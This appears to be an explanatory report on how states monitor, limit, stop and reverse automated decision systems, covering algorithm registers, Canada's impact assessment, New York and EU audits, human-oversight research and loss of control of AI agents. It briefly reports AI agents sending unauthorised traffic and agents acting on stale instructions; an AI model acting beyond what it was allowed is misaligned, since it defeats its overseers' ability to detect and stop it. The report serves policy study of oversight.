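# Can the State Keep Control of Deployed Algorithms, Including Superintelligent Ones?

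## What it means for a state to control an algorithm

Governments and companies use software to make many of their decisions. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or resources. It may use anything from a fixed rule to a model that has learned from data. State control of algorithms means that public authorities can monitor these systems, limit them, stop them and repair any harm they cause. Safety engineers and computer security researchers worked on parts of this problem long before advanced AI existed. It is still disputed how much of their work applies to systems that act faster than officials can, or that may one day be more capable than officials.

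### The systems in question

A benefit-scoring rule is the simplest case. It scores each claimant's risk of fraud, and officials investigate those with high scores. Even systems this simple can do serious harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites benefit applicants in the Netherlands whom AI wrongly flagged for fraud. Trading programs act much faster, buying and selling securities by themselves, often in fractions of a second. According to *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015), they made about seventy per cent of financial market transactions.

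An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many steps itself, such as running code or using accounts. A ministry might tell one to keep its supplier records up to date and then leave it running for months. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that an agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps acting after the person who gave the instruction has moved on. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power ("compute") can run it. Once strangers have copied the weights, nobody can reliably recall them the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car.

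A superintelligent system, which remains hypothetical, would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. One possible route to such a system is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input.

The developer, who builds a system, may not be the deployer, who puts it to use. For example, a contractor may build a scoring rule that a welfare agency deploys. The contractor knows how the rule works, while the agency hears from the people the rule hurts. Control can fail simply because neither tells the other what it knows.

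### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common reassurance that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. As evidence, he cited draughts programs that adjusted their own strategy by reviewing past games. After ten to twenty hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

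Wiener's argument applies even to a machine that is no cleverer than its user. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, and then "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because the body sends no signals about where the limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop it at any time but goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

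David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a slower version of the trap in 1980. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, society can easily change a technology in its early years but does not yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people and institutions rearrange their habits around the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it.

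Collingridge offered remedies for the dilemma, so it seems wrong to read it, as some do, as a reason for despair. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to keep decisions "corrigible", or open to correction. Decisions are easier to correct in a system of many small units than in one with a few large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

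Helbing, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote that governments wanting to stay in control must regulate and supervise the use of superintelligent systems, with help from qualified experts and independent scientists. He also wanted such systems to have built-in destruction mechanisms and outsiders to check their conclusions. He recommended this supervision but did not show that supervisors could do the job. He doubted that people could control a few extremely powerful machines and preferred to spread intelligence across many smaller ones.

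### Four abilities, and the people who hold them

In this report, control of an algorithm means the ability to detect a problem, limit the system, stop it, and undo its effects. The list is adapted from Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose short version is detect, challenge, stop and reverse. Limiting comes from their longer definition, which includes constraining an action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Challenge, in which somebody disputes the decision to let a system run, is left out because it is part of the deliberation that has to happen between noticing a problem and acting on it.

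An agency might detect a problem with the scoring rule by noticing that it flags part-time workers five times as often as everyone else. It limits the rule by letting a high score trigger a letter but never a suspension of payments. It stops the rule by switching it off, and undoes the effects by repaying people and clearing their records. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that with AI generally, once people have acted on harmful outputs or the effects have spread into other systems, halting the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that where nobody can undo an effect, control exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand.

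They also distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, limit or stop the system. It includes kill switches, meaning any mechanisms for quickly halting a system, from revoking its credentials to cutting its power. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use these technical controls.

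A state can have the authority to intervene but be unable to do so when needed. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight in February 2014, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning. Switzerland knew about the hijacking, but its air force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. Companies that use AI have a similar problem. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an industry report in which 42 per cent of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, though the person in that role often could not halt a deployment.

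Human oversight and audits are two familiar parts of institutional control. In human oversight, a person reviews a system's outputs or actions and can overrule them. In an audit, someone other than the people who run the system examines it against stated criteria. Auditors can report faults, but that does not give them the power to stop the system, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose named decision owners and outside supervisors with the authority to stop it.

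Chin and colleagues think definitions of this sort are misplaced. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and think power over a machine matters only as a means to that. They observe that a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. They also give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts lose control of their own work although no machine has taken control of anything, and a kill switch would not help. The objection has force, and this report returns to it below when discussing whom control serves. But it is much easier for an inspector to test whether an agency has the four abilities than whether it is "achieving society's goals". This report uses "loss of control" in the narrower sense it has in AI research, to mean a situation in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous,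 general-purpose AI system. A bad scoring rule does not meet that definition, even if it ruins lives.

### The timing yardstick

All four abilities are worthless if they come too late. The intervention window is the time between the start of a harmful action and the point after which nobody can prevent or repair its effects. Control holds only if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the decision < intervention window.**

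The table applies this test to two systems. All the numbers are invented.

| | Benefit-scoring rule | Trading program |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Claimants wrongly lose payments and face eviction | Faulty orders use up the firm's capital |
| Time to detect | 21 days | 5 seconds |
| Time to decide | 10 days | 90 seconds |
| Time to carry out | 5 days | 2 seconds |
| Total | 36 days | 97 seconds |
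| Intervention window | 60 days | 45 seconds |
| Result | Control holds, with 24 days to spare | Control fails by 52 seconds |

The trading firm reacts far faster than the welfare agency but still fails. Even instant detection would not be enough, because deciding and acting would still take 92 seconds. The firm would need to decide in advance, for example by setting a rule that cuts the program off after a fixed loss. Deciding would then take almost no time, and the total would fall to about seven seconds. People would still exercise control, but they would do so when they chose the threshold. The agency could also fail if complaints took 50 days to reach someone who could see the pattern, because the total would then be 65 days and the first evictions would already have happened.

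Versions of this inequality are old. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed it as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must last longer than it takes to detect an attack and respond to it. In his example of a jewellery shop with no effective protection, detection and response together take 121 seconds, so robbers have about two minutes. The window glass only has to hold until the police arrive.

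Before a plant opens, chemical engineers calculate the window an operator will have to respond to an alarm. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the gap between the alarm reading and the hazard reading by the rate of change. One compressor in the paper had an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C. If the temperature climbed by 4 °C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes to detect the fault, understand it, decide and act. Industry guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. All three scenarios simulated in the paper fell well short of that, so an operator with an alarm did not count as an effective layer of protection in any of them. Engineers can calculate the window because they know the physics of the equipment. Nobody has an equivalent equation for an AI agent with internet access, so any figure for its window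 is an estimate.

Detection is often the longest of the three terms. Farhang and Grossklags collected 150 publicly reported hacking and malware incidents with exact discovery times, and found that victims took 198 days on average to notice. Only about a third noticed within 60 days. The average is only a rough guide, because the records stop at 2016 and cover only incidents that became public. In the few cases that also recorded when the data was taken, the thieves had generally finished before anyone noticed.

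People and systems can also pick up a signal without recognising the problem behind it. Chin and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software registered her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. For the yardstick, the detection clock should therefore run until somebody who can act recognises the problem.

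*Governing at Machine Speed* cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. The paper calls it an "architectural impossibility" for a process to intervene in that time if a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act. The figure comes from a vendor of security products and describes an unusually fast case, but it does show that a person could not approve each event at that speed. Automatic controls are still possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause, and that some safeguards block a hazardous action without having to detect anything.

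The inequality also simplifies in other ways. The steps can overlap, in which case the sum overstates the delay. The delay also depends on the number of cases, since an office that can correct one wrongful decision in five days may need years to correct twenty thousand. And the terms affect each other. Collingridge's dilemma is, in effect, that the longer a society takes to detect a harm, the longer it will need to carry out a remedy. The state can also lengthen the window by limiting what a system can do and by making its actions reversible. A cap on hourly spending slows the damage, and a payment that the agency can reverse leaves more time to find the mistake. Better detection and a quicker stop shorten the delay on the other side of the inequality.

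### User, regulator and possible abuser

A state uses algorithms and regulates other people's, and it may abuse both roles. When a state agency runs its own system, such as a welfare agency's scoring rule, the state can in principle switch it off by internal order. As a regulator, it must learn of the problem from someone else's records, issue an order to the company and wait for it to comply, and each step adds delay. The two roles can also conflict. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies on which they depend for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. An official who orders a supplier to shut down a model may therefore also halt work in the official's own department.

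Abuse is a different kind of problem because better control makes it worse. Helbing warned that states could use digital devices to steer people's decisions towards healthier habits or "certain election results". Suppose a ministry instructs its benefit system to give the highest fraud scores to people who have attended protests. The system follows the instruction exactly, and officials can monitor, adjust and halt it in minutes, so it easily passes the timing test. The purpose is wrong, but the four abilities do not measure purpose. A government with a lawful power to stop private algorithms could likewise use that power against a news service that embarrasses it.

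A system that obeys the state does not necessarily serve society. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls AI systems misaligned if their goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". A system can satisfy one of these parties while working against another. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that control is always relative to somebody, so a ministry may have control over a system while claimants have none.

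There is some merit in the argument that a machine comes closest to serving society by obeying an elected government, since that government is society's agent. Officials whom voters can remove have a better claim to direct such systems than a company does, and a machine that overrode ministers for the public's own good would also be alarming. But elected governments break the law, mistreat minorities and try to stay in office, and an obedient algorithm would help them do so without relying on clerks who might refuse. Helbing proposed giving opposition parties and their experts access to any superintelligent machine that the governing parties use, because someone has to choose the goal that the machine maximises, and that choice is political. However, he also wrote that powerful tools attract people who want power, including criminals and extremists, and that no protection against misuse is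 complete. Each additional group with access is therefore one more that might misuse the machine or let it be stolen.

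## Finding out which algorithms are in use and whether they follow the rules

Officials cannot control a system they do not know exists. Governments that supervise algorithms therefore tend to list the systems in use, assess each one before it starts work, set conditions on its use, and audit whether the operator meets them. Most of this work serves detection, and its recurring weakness is that the list, the assessment and often the audit depend on information from the organisation being checked.

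### Listing the systems

The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. A public body fills in a template describing a tool and its role in decisions, and the government publishes the record. According to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the template has a plain-language tier for the public and a detailed tier for experts. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that the standard became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers).

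The Dutch Algorithm Register takes entries from all kinds of public bodies, including municipalities. One entry describes a decision tree that the health inspectorate uses to choose which new care providers to look at first. A reader can see what the tool does, whether it is in use, and that the inspectorate carried out a data protection impact assessment.

China's filing system covers mainly private companies. Since March 2022, an online service whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The regulator later extended filing to services that generate text, images and voices. Companies submit a security self-assessment, but the public sees only a short description of the algorithm's purpose and workings. The first published batch, in August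 2022, listed 30 algorithms.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Central departments and arm's-length bodies | Public bodies at all levels | Online services that could influence public opinion |
| What the public sees | A plain summary and a technical account | Purpose, status and type of impact assessment | A short description |
| Entries | 125 (April 2026) | 1,421 (April 2026) | Several thousand, released in batches |
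| Known gaps | Many arm's-length bodies' tools | Algorithms that agencies have not yet found or described | Self-assessments, and the state's own systems |

The Dutch total comes from the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), which showed 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 513 participating organisations by June 2026. The Dutch list is eleven times as long as the British one but not necessarily eleven times as complete, because it covers town halls and includes simple decision trees, while the British list is mostly about central government. Measuring completeness would also require knowing how many systems exist, which hardly anybody does.

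The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had four algorithms in the register before a task force identified 38 in operation, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The agency then raised its published total to 13. Some of the remainder may have been too minor to need an entry, but before the search the register listed only a small part of what the agency was running. Members of parliament have complained that the register is filling slowly, and the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer.

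The British government met its own deadline at the end of 2025, but the commitment covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and left out the public bodies associated with those departments. New York City has a similar weakness. A state audit covered by City & State (2026) found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. In Australia, government bodies must publish statements about their use of AI, but researchers found many of them hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

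Even a complete register would only help an inspector find the algorithms to check. For example, the Dutch register's entry on the health inspectorate does not show whether the decision tree picks the right care providers.

### Assessing a system before use

Canada has one of the most mechanical procedures for prior assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system in administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire that adds risk points if, for example, the system affects people's income or uses personal data. It adds mitigation points if, for example, the department has consulted outsiders or has a way to correct errors.

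Take the benefit-scoring rule again, and suppose that a Canadian department wants to use it to decide whose payments to suspend. The claimants are poor, a wrong suspension could cost them their homes, and the data come from several agencies. Suppose these answers earn 58 per cent of the available risk points (an invented figure). The directive has four impact levels:

- Level I, up to 25 per cent: little or no effect on people.
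- Level II, 26 to 50 per cent: moderate effects, probably reversible.
- Level III, 51 to 75 per cent: serious effects that are hard to reverse.
- Level IV, above 75 per cent: very serious and irreversible effects.

At 58 per cent, the rule falls in Level III. A person must make the final decision in each case, and the department's most senior official must approve the system before it operates. The department must also get an outside review, tell claimants about the automation, and have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. A Level IV system would need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

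If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15 per cent; otherwise the score stays the same. Here the reduction would bring the score to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 per cent and move the rule from Level III to Level II. Outside review and notice would still apply, but the system could suspend payments without a person making the final decision, and the senior official would no longer have to approve it.

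Good safeguards make a system less dangerous, and departments need some incentive to adopt them, so there is a reason for the discount. But it seems odd that a department can avoid human review by promising other protections when the possible harm to a claimant is the same. The department also answers the questions itself, though it must publish the results, so outsiders who read them can dispute an implausible answer. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) reports that Canada's public AI register now covers 400 uses of AI across federal institutions. The register covers more than the assessment does, because many of those uses do not involve decisions about individuals.

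### Setting conditions, and Europe's postponement of them

An assessment achieves little unless it leads to conditions. Michael Santoro, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that these conditions matter more than later checks. Santoro writes that audits and periodic approvals come "too late in the decision cycle", because the designers have already chosen what the system will optimise. In Santoro's invented example, a city platform runs traffic, electricity pricing and police patrols. An auditor checking it for malfunctions would find none, even though it sends more patrols to areas with more recorded crime, where they record more crime and so draw still more patrols.

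Santoro wants legislators and city leaders to decide in advance what such a system may optimise, which data it may use, when a person must step in and when the system must pause. Suppliers would have to show that they meet these limits before winning a contract. Henderson and Scrimgeour want governments to write inspection rights into their contracts so that officials can examine suppliers' systems. A public body has much more bargaining power before it signs a contract than after its staff come to depend on the product. Audits are still needed to check whether the supplier kept to the limits and whether the city chose sensible ones.

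The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to put such conditions into law. It classes systems as high-risk if they perform certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants or judging eligibility for public benefits, or if they serve as safety components in products such as machinery. Developers will have to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, meet standards of accuracy and security, and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have duties too, and public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the systems that perform sensitive tasks.

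None of those duties is in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to start. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Other parts of the act do apply. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, most of the outright bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models, supervisory authorities and the bodies that will certify high-risk systems followed that August. Transparency duties generally began on 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On 2 December 2026 the EU also began to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without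 their consent. The duty to register high-risk systems in an EU database has not been postponed, but the definition of a high-risk system has, so for now no system seems to need registering.

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. That is a fair reason, since a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that isn't finished. The delay leaves people whom the systems judge in the meantime with less protection. An applicant rejected by hiring software in Berlin can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act does not yet require the supplier to keep the logs and documents that might prove the applicant's case.

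### Auditing hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to pay an independent auditor to test the tools each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tools. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

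The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 would comply by publishing it.

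*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

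Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude from this that non-compliance is 95 per cent. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The law applies to the first because it gives the score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview and CV 30 per cent each. It does not apply to the second, which gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 30. The weighting is internal, and no applicant can see it. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly say the law does not cover them if they make sure that human managers play the predominant role.

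An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may use no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean that 90 per cent of employers complied if 20 of the 391 used covered tools, but only 6 per cent if 300 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

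The published audits are probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a clear motive to do so, because publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fines, which the researchers calculate at no more than $547,500 a year for each employer. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

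The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". The consultants Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Most of the calls did not reach the responsible department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

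The Comptroller also re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found minimal non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had therefore missed problems in documents available to it. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the finding can't be used to estimate how many of the employers that published none were breaking the law.

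The two investigations disagree on whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. These two refusals matter most because applicants can hardly complain about software they do not know an employer is using, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

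### Auditing large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids much of this uncertainty. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates the companies covered, so a platform cannot quietly decide that the rules do not apply to it. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in court and lost at first instance.

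The audit is also much broader than New York's. The auditor checks, among other things, how the platform assesses and reduces the risks of its recommendation algorithms, and may demand data and access to premises. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to state what it will change or justify leaving things as they are. It must later publish the audit report and this response.

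In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, formerly Twitter. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The audits contributed little to this result, since the Commission opened the case in December 2023 and set out its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audit reports. The decisive factor was the Commission's power to demand documents itself and to threaten fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. No regulator with comparable powers backed the auditors under Local Law 144.

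Even so, the X case took two years from opening to fine. Yearly audits are slow too. If a platform changes its recommendation algorithm the day after an audit finishes, auditors may not detect any resulting harm for a year. A yearly audit may suit a slow problem such as a poor archive of advertisements, but it would come far too late for the benefit-scoring rule in the earlier example, where claimants faced eviction after 60 days.

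### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws addressing the quality of auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, 2026). Hiring one is voluntary. If a developer does hire one and someone later sues over harm from the system, the court may consider an audit performed to a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case.

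AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI law, and the public can report misconduct. Auditors who break the rules risk removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. The bill's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), shows that legislators weakened one protection. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against conflicts of interest.

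Business groups had given a practical reason to set rules for auditors before requiring audits. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), they called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common standards. The committee counted several earlier bills from which legislators had dropped mandatory audits, and thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors. If that is right, the new laws may make a mandate easier to pass. Illinois's legislature did not wait, and in 2026 passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers.

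The usual objection to all these schemes is that the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who gives too many bad results may lose customers, even if no single fee depends on the outcome. SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates and forbids only fees that depend on the result. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms also choose and pay their auditors, but the Act adds somewhat stricter rules to the same ban. An auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months, must promise not to do so in the following twelve, and may not audit it for more than ten years running.

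There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors' independence matters. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a share of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell from it how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Judging an AI system is also less clear-cut than measuring emissions, which probably gives an auditor more room to please a client.

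According to the committee's analysis, the AI company Anthropic has proposed something similar for frontier models, in which government money or a common fund would pay evaluators so that none depended on a single developer. SB 813 contains no such fund. A Californian developer may choose its own verifier and negotiate the fee, or have no audit.

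## Keeping officials able to overrule an algorithm

An auditor may examine a system once a year, and the system can decide thousands of cases between audits. Legislators therefore often also require human oversight of individual decisions, so that an official can stop a mistake before it affects the person concerned. This works only if officials can spot the mistakes, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging.

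### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still insist that a human look at the case.

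An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by paying someone to approve whatever the computer proposes, according to guidelines from European data protection authorities quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidelines require oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and they bar organisations from avoiding the law by "fabricating human involvement". According to the consultation paper, however, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

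The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had rejected an applicant after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might cover a welfare agency whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score, although the case involved two separate companies. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, credits this ruling and another on airline passenger data with linking fairness to human intervention.

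Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. Deployers will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed all these requirements until at least December 2027. Canada's directive already requires a person to make the final decision at its top two impact levels, but a department can meet that requirement with a reviewer who never notices an error.

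### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all 41 assume people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and that most research shows people can't.

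Officials sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes overrule it when they shouldn't. In a trial of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but they tend to do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Several policies recommend explaining the algorithm's reasoning to the reviewer, but according to Green, explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

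Green also claims that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this is circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

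The rules can also shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

The Loomis and Detroit cases show that officials point to human oversight when defending their tools, but not that they would have given up the tools without that defence. Detroit might well have kept facial recognition anyway.

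Green does not want to remove the humans and let the algorithms run alone. The paper proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system before adopting it:

1. The agency checks whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this category.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm may largely run a decision that needs little discretion. An unreliable one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In the mixed cases, people decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.
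3. It tests whether people can oversee this particular system, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use it.
4. It publishes the results, and the public or an elected body decides whether the system may go ahead.

The second step might separate two uses of the benefit-scoring rule that agencies easily confuse. Choosing which claims to check mostly requires prediction. Suspending someone's payments also requires discretion, because it means weighing hardship, explanations and missing documents.

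Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something like the fourth step for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the City Council has discussed and approved it. Agencies would still write their own justifications, as they do with Canada's questionnaire, but a council could ask to see the test results. It could also refuse a system whose purpose is wrong, such as targeting protesters, because even perfect reviewers could not fix that problem.

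### How professionals respond to algorithmic advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Its researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

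The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups. One group decided unaided, one received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when a program graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the program. Yet the advice still affected their choices. Unaided participants favoured women, while those advised by the fair program showed no preference and those advised by the discriminatory program discriminated against women. Reviewers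 can therefore pass on a program's bias even if they often reject its advice.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the algorithm. The stakes were only a few euros and no participant was acting as a public official, so the exact percentages may not apply in a welfare office.

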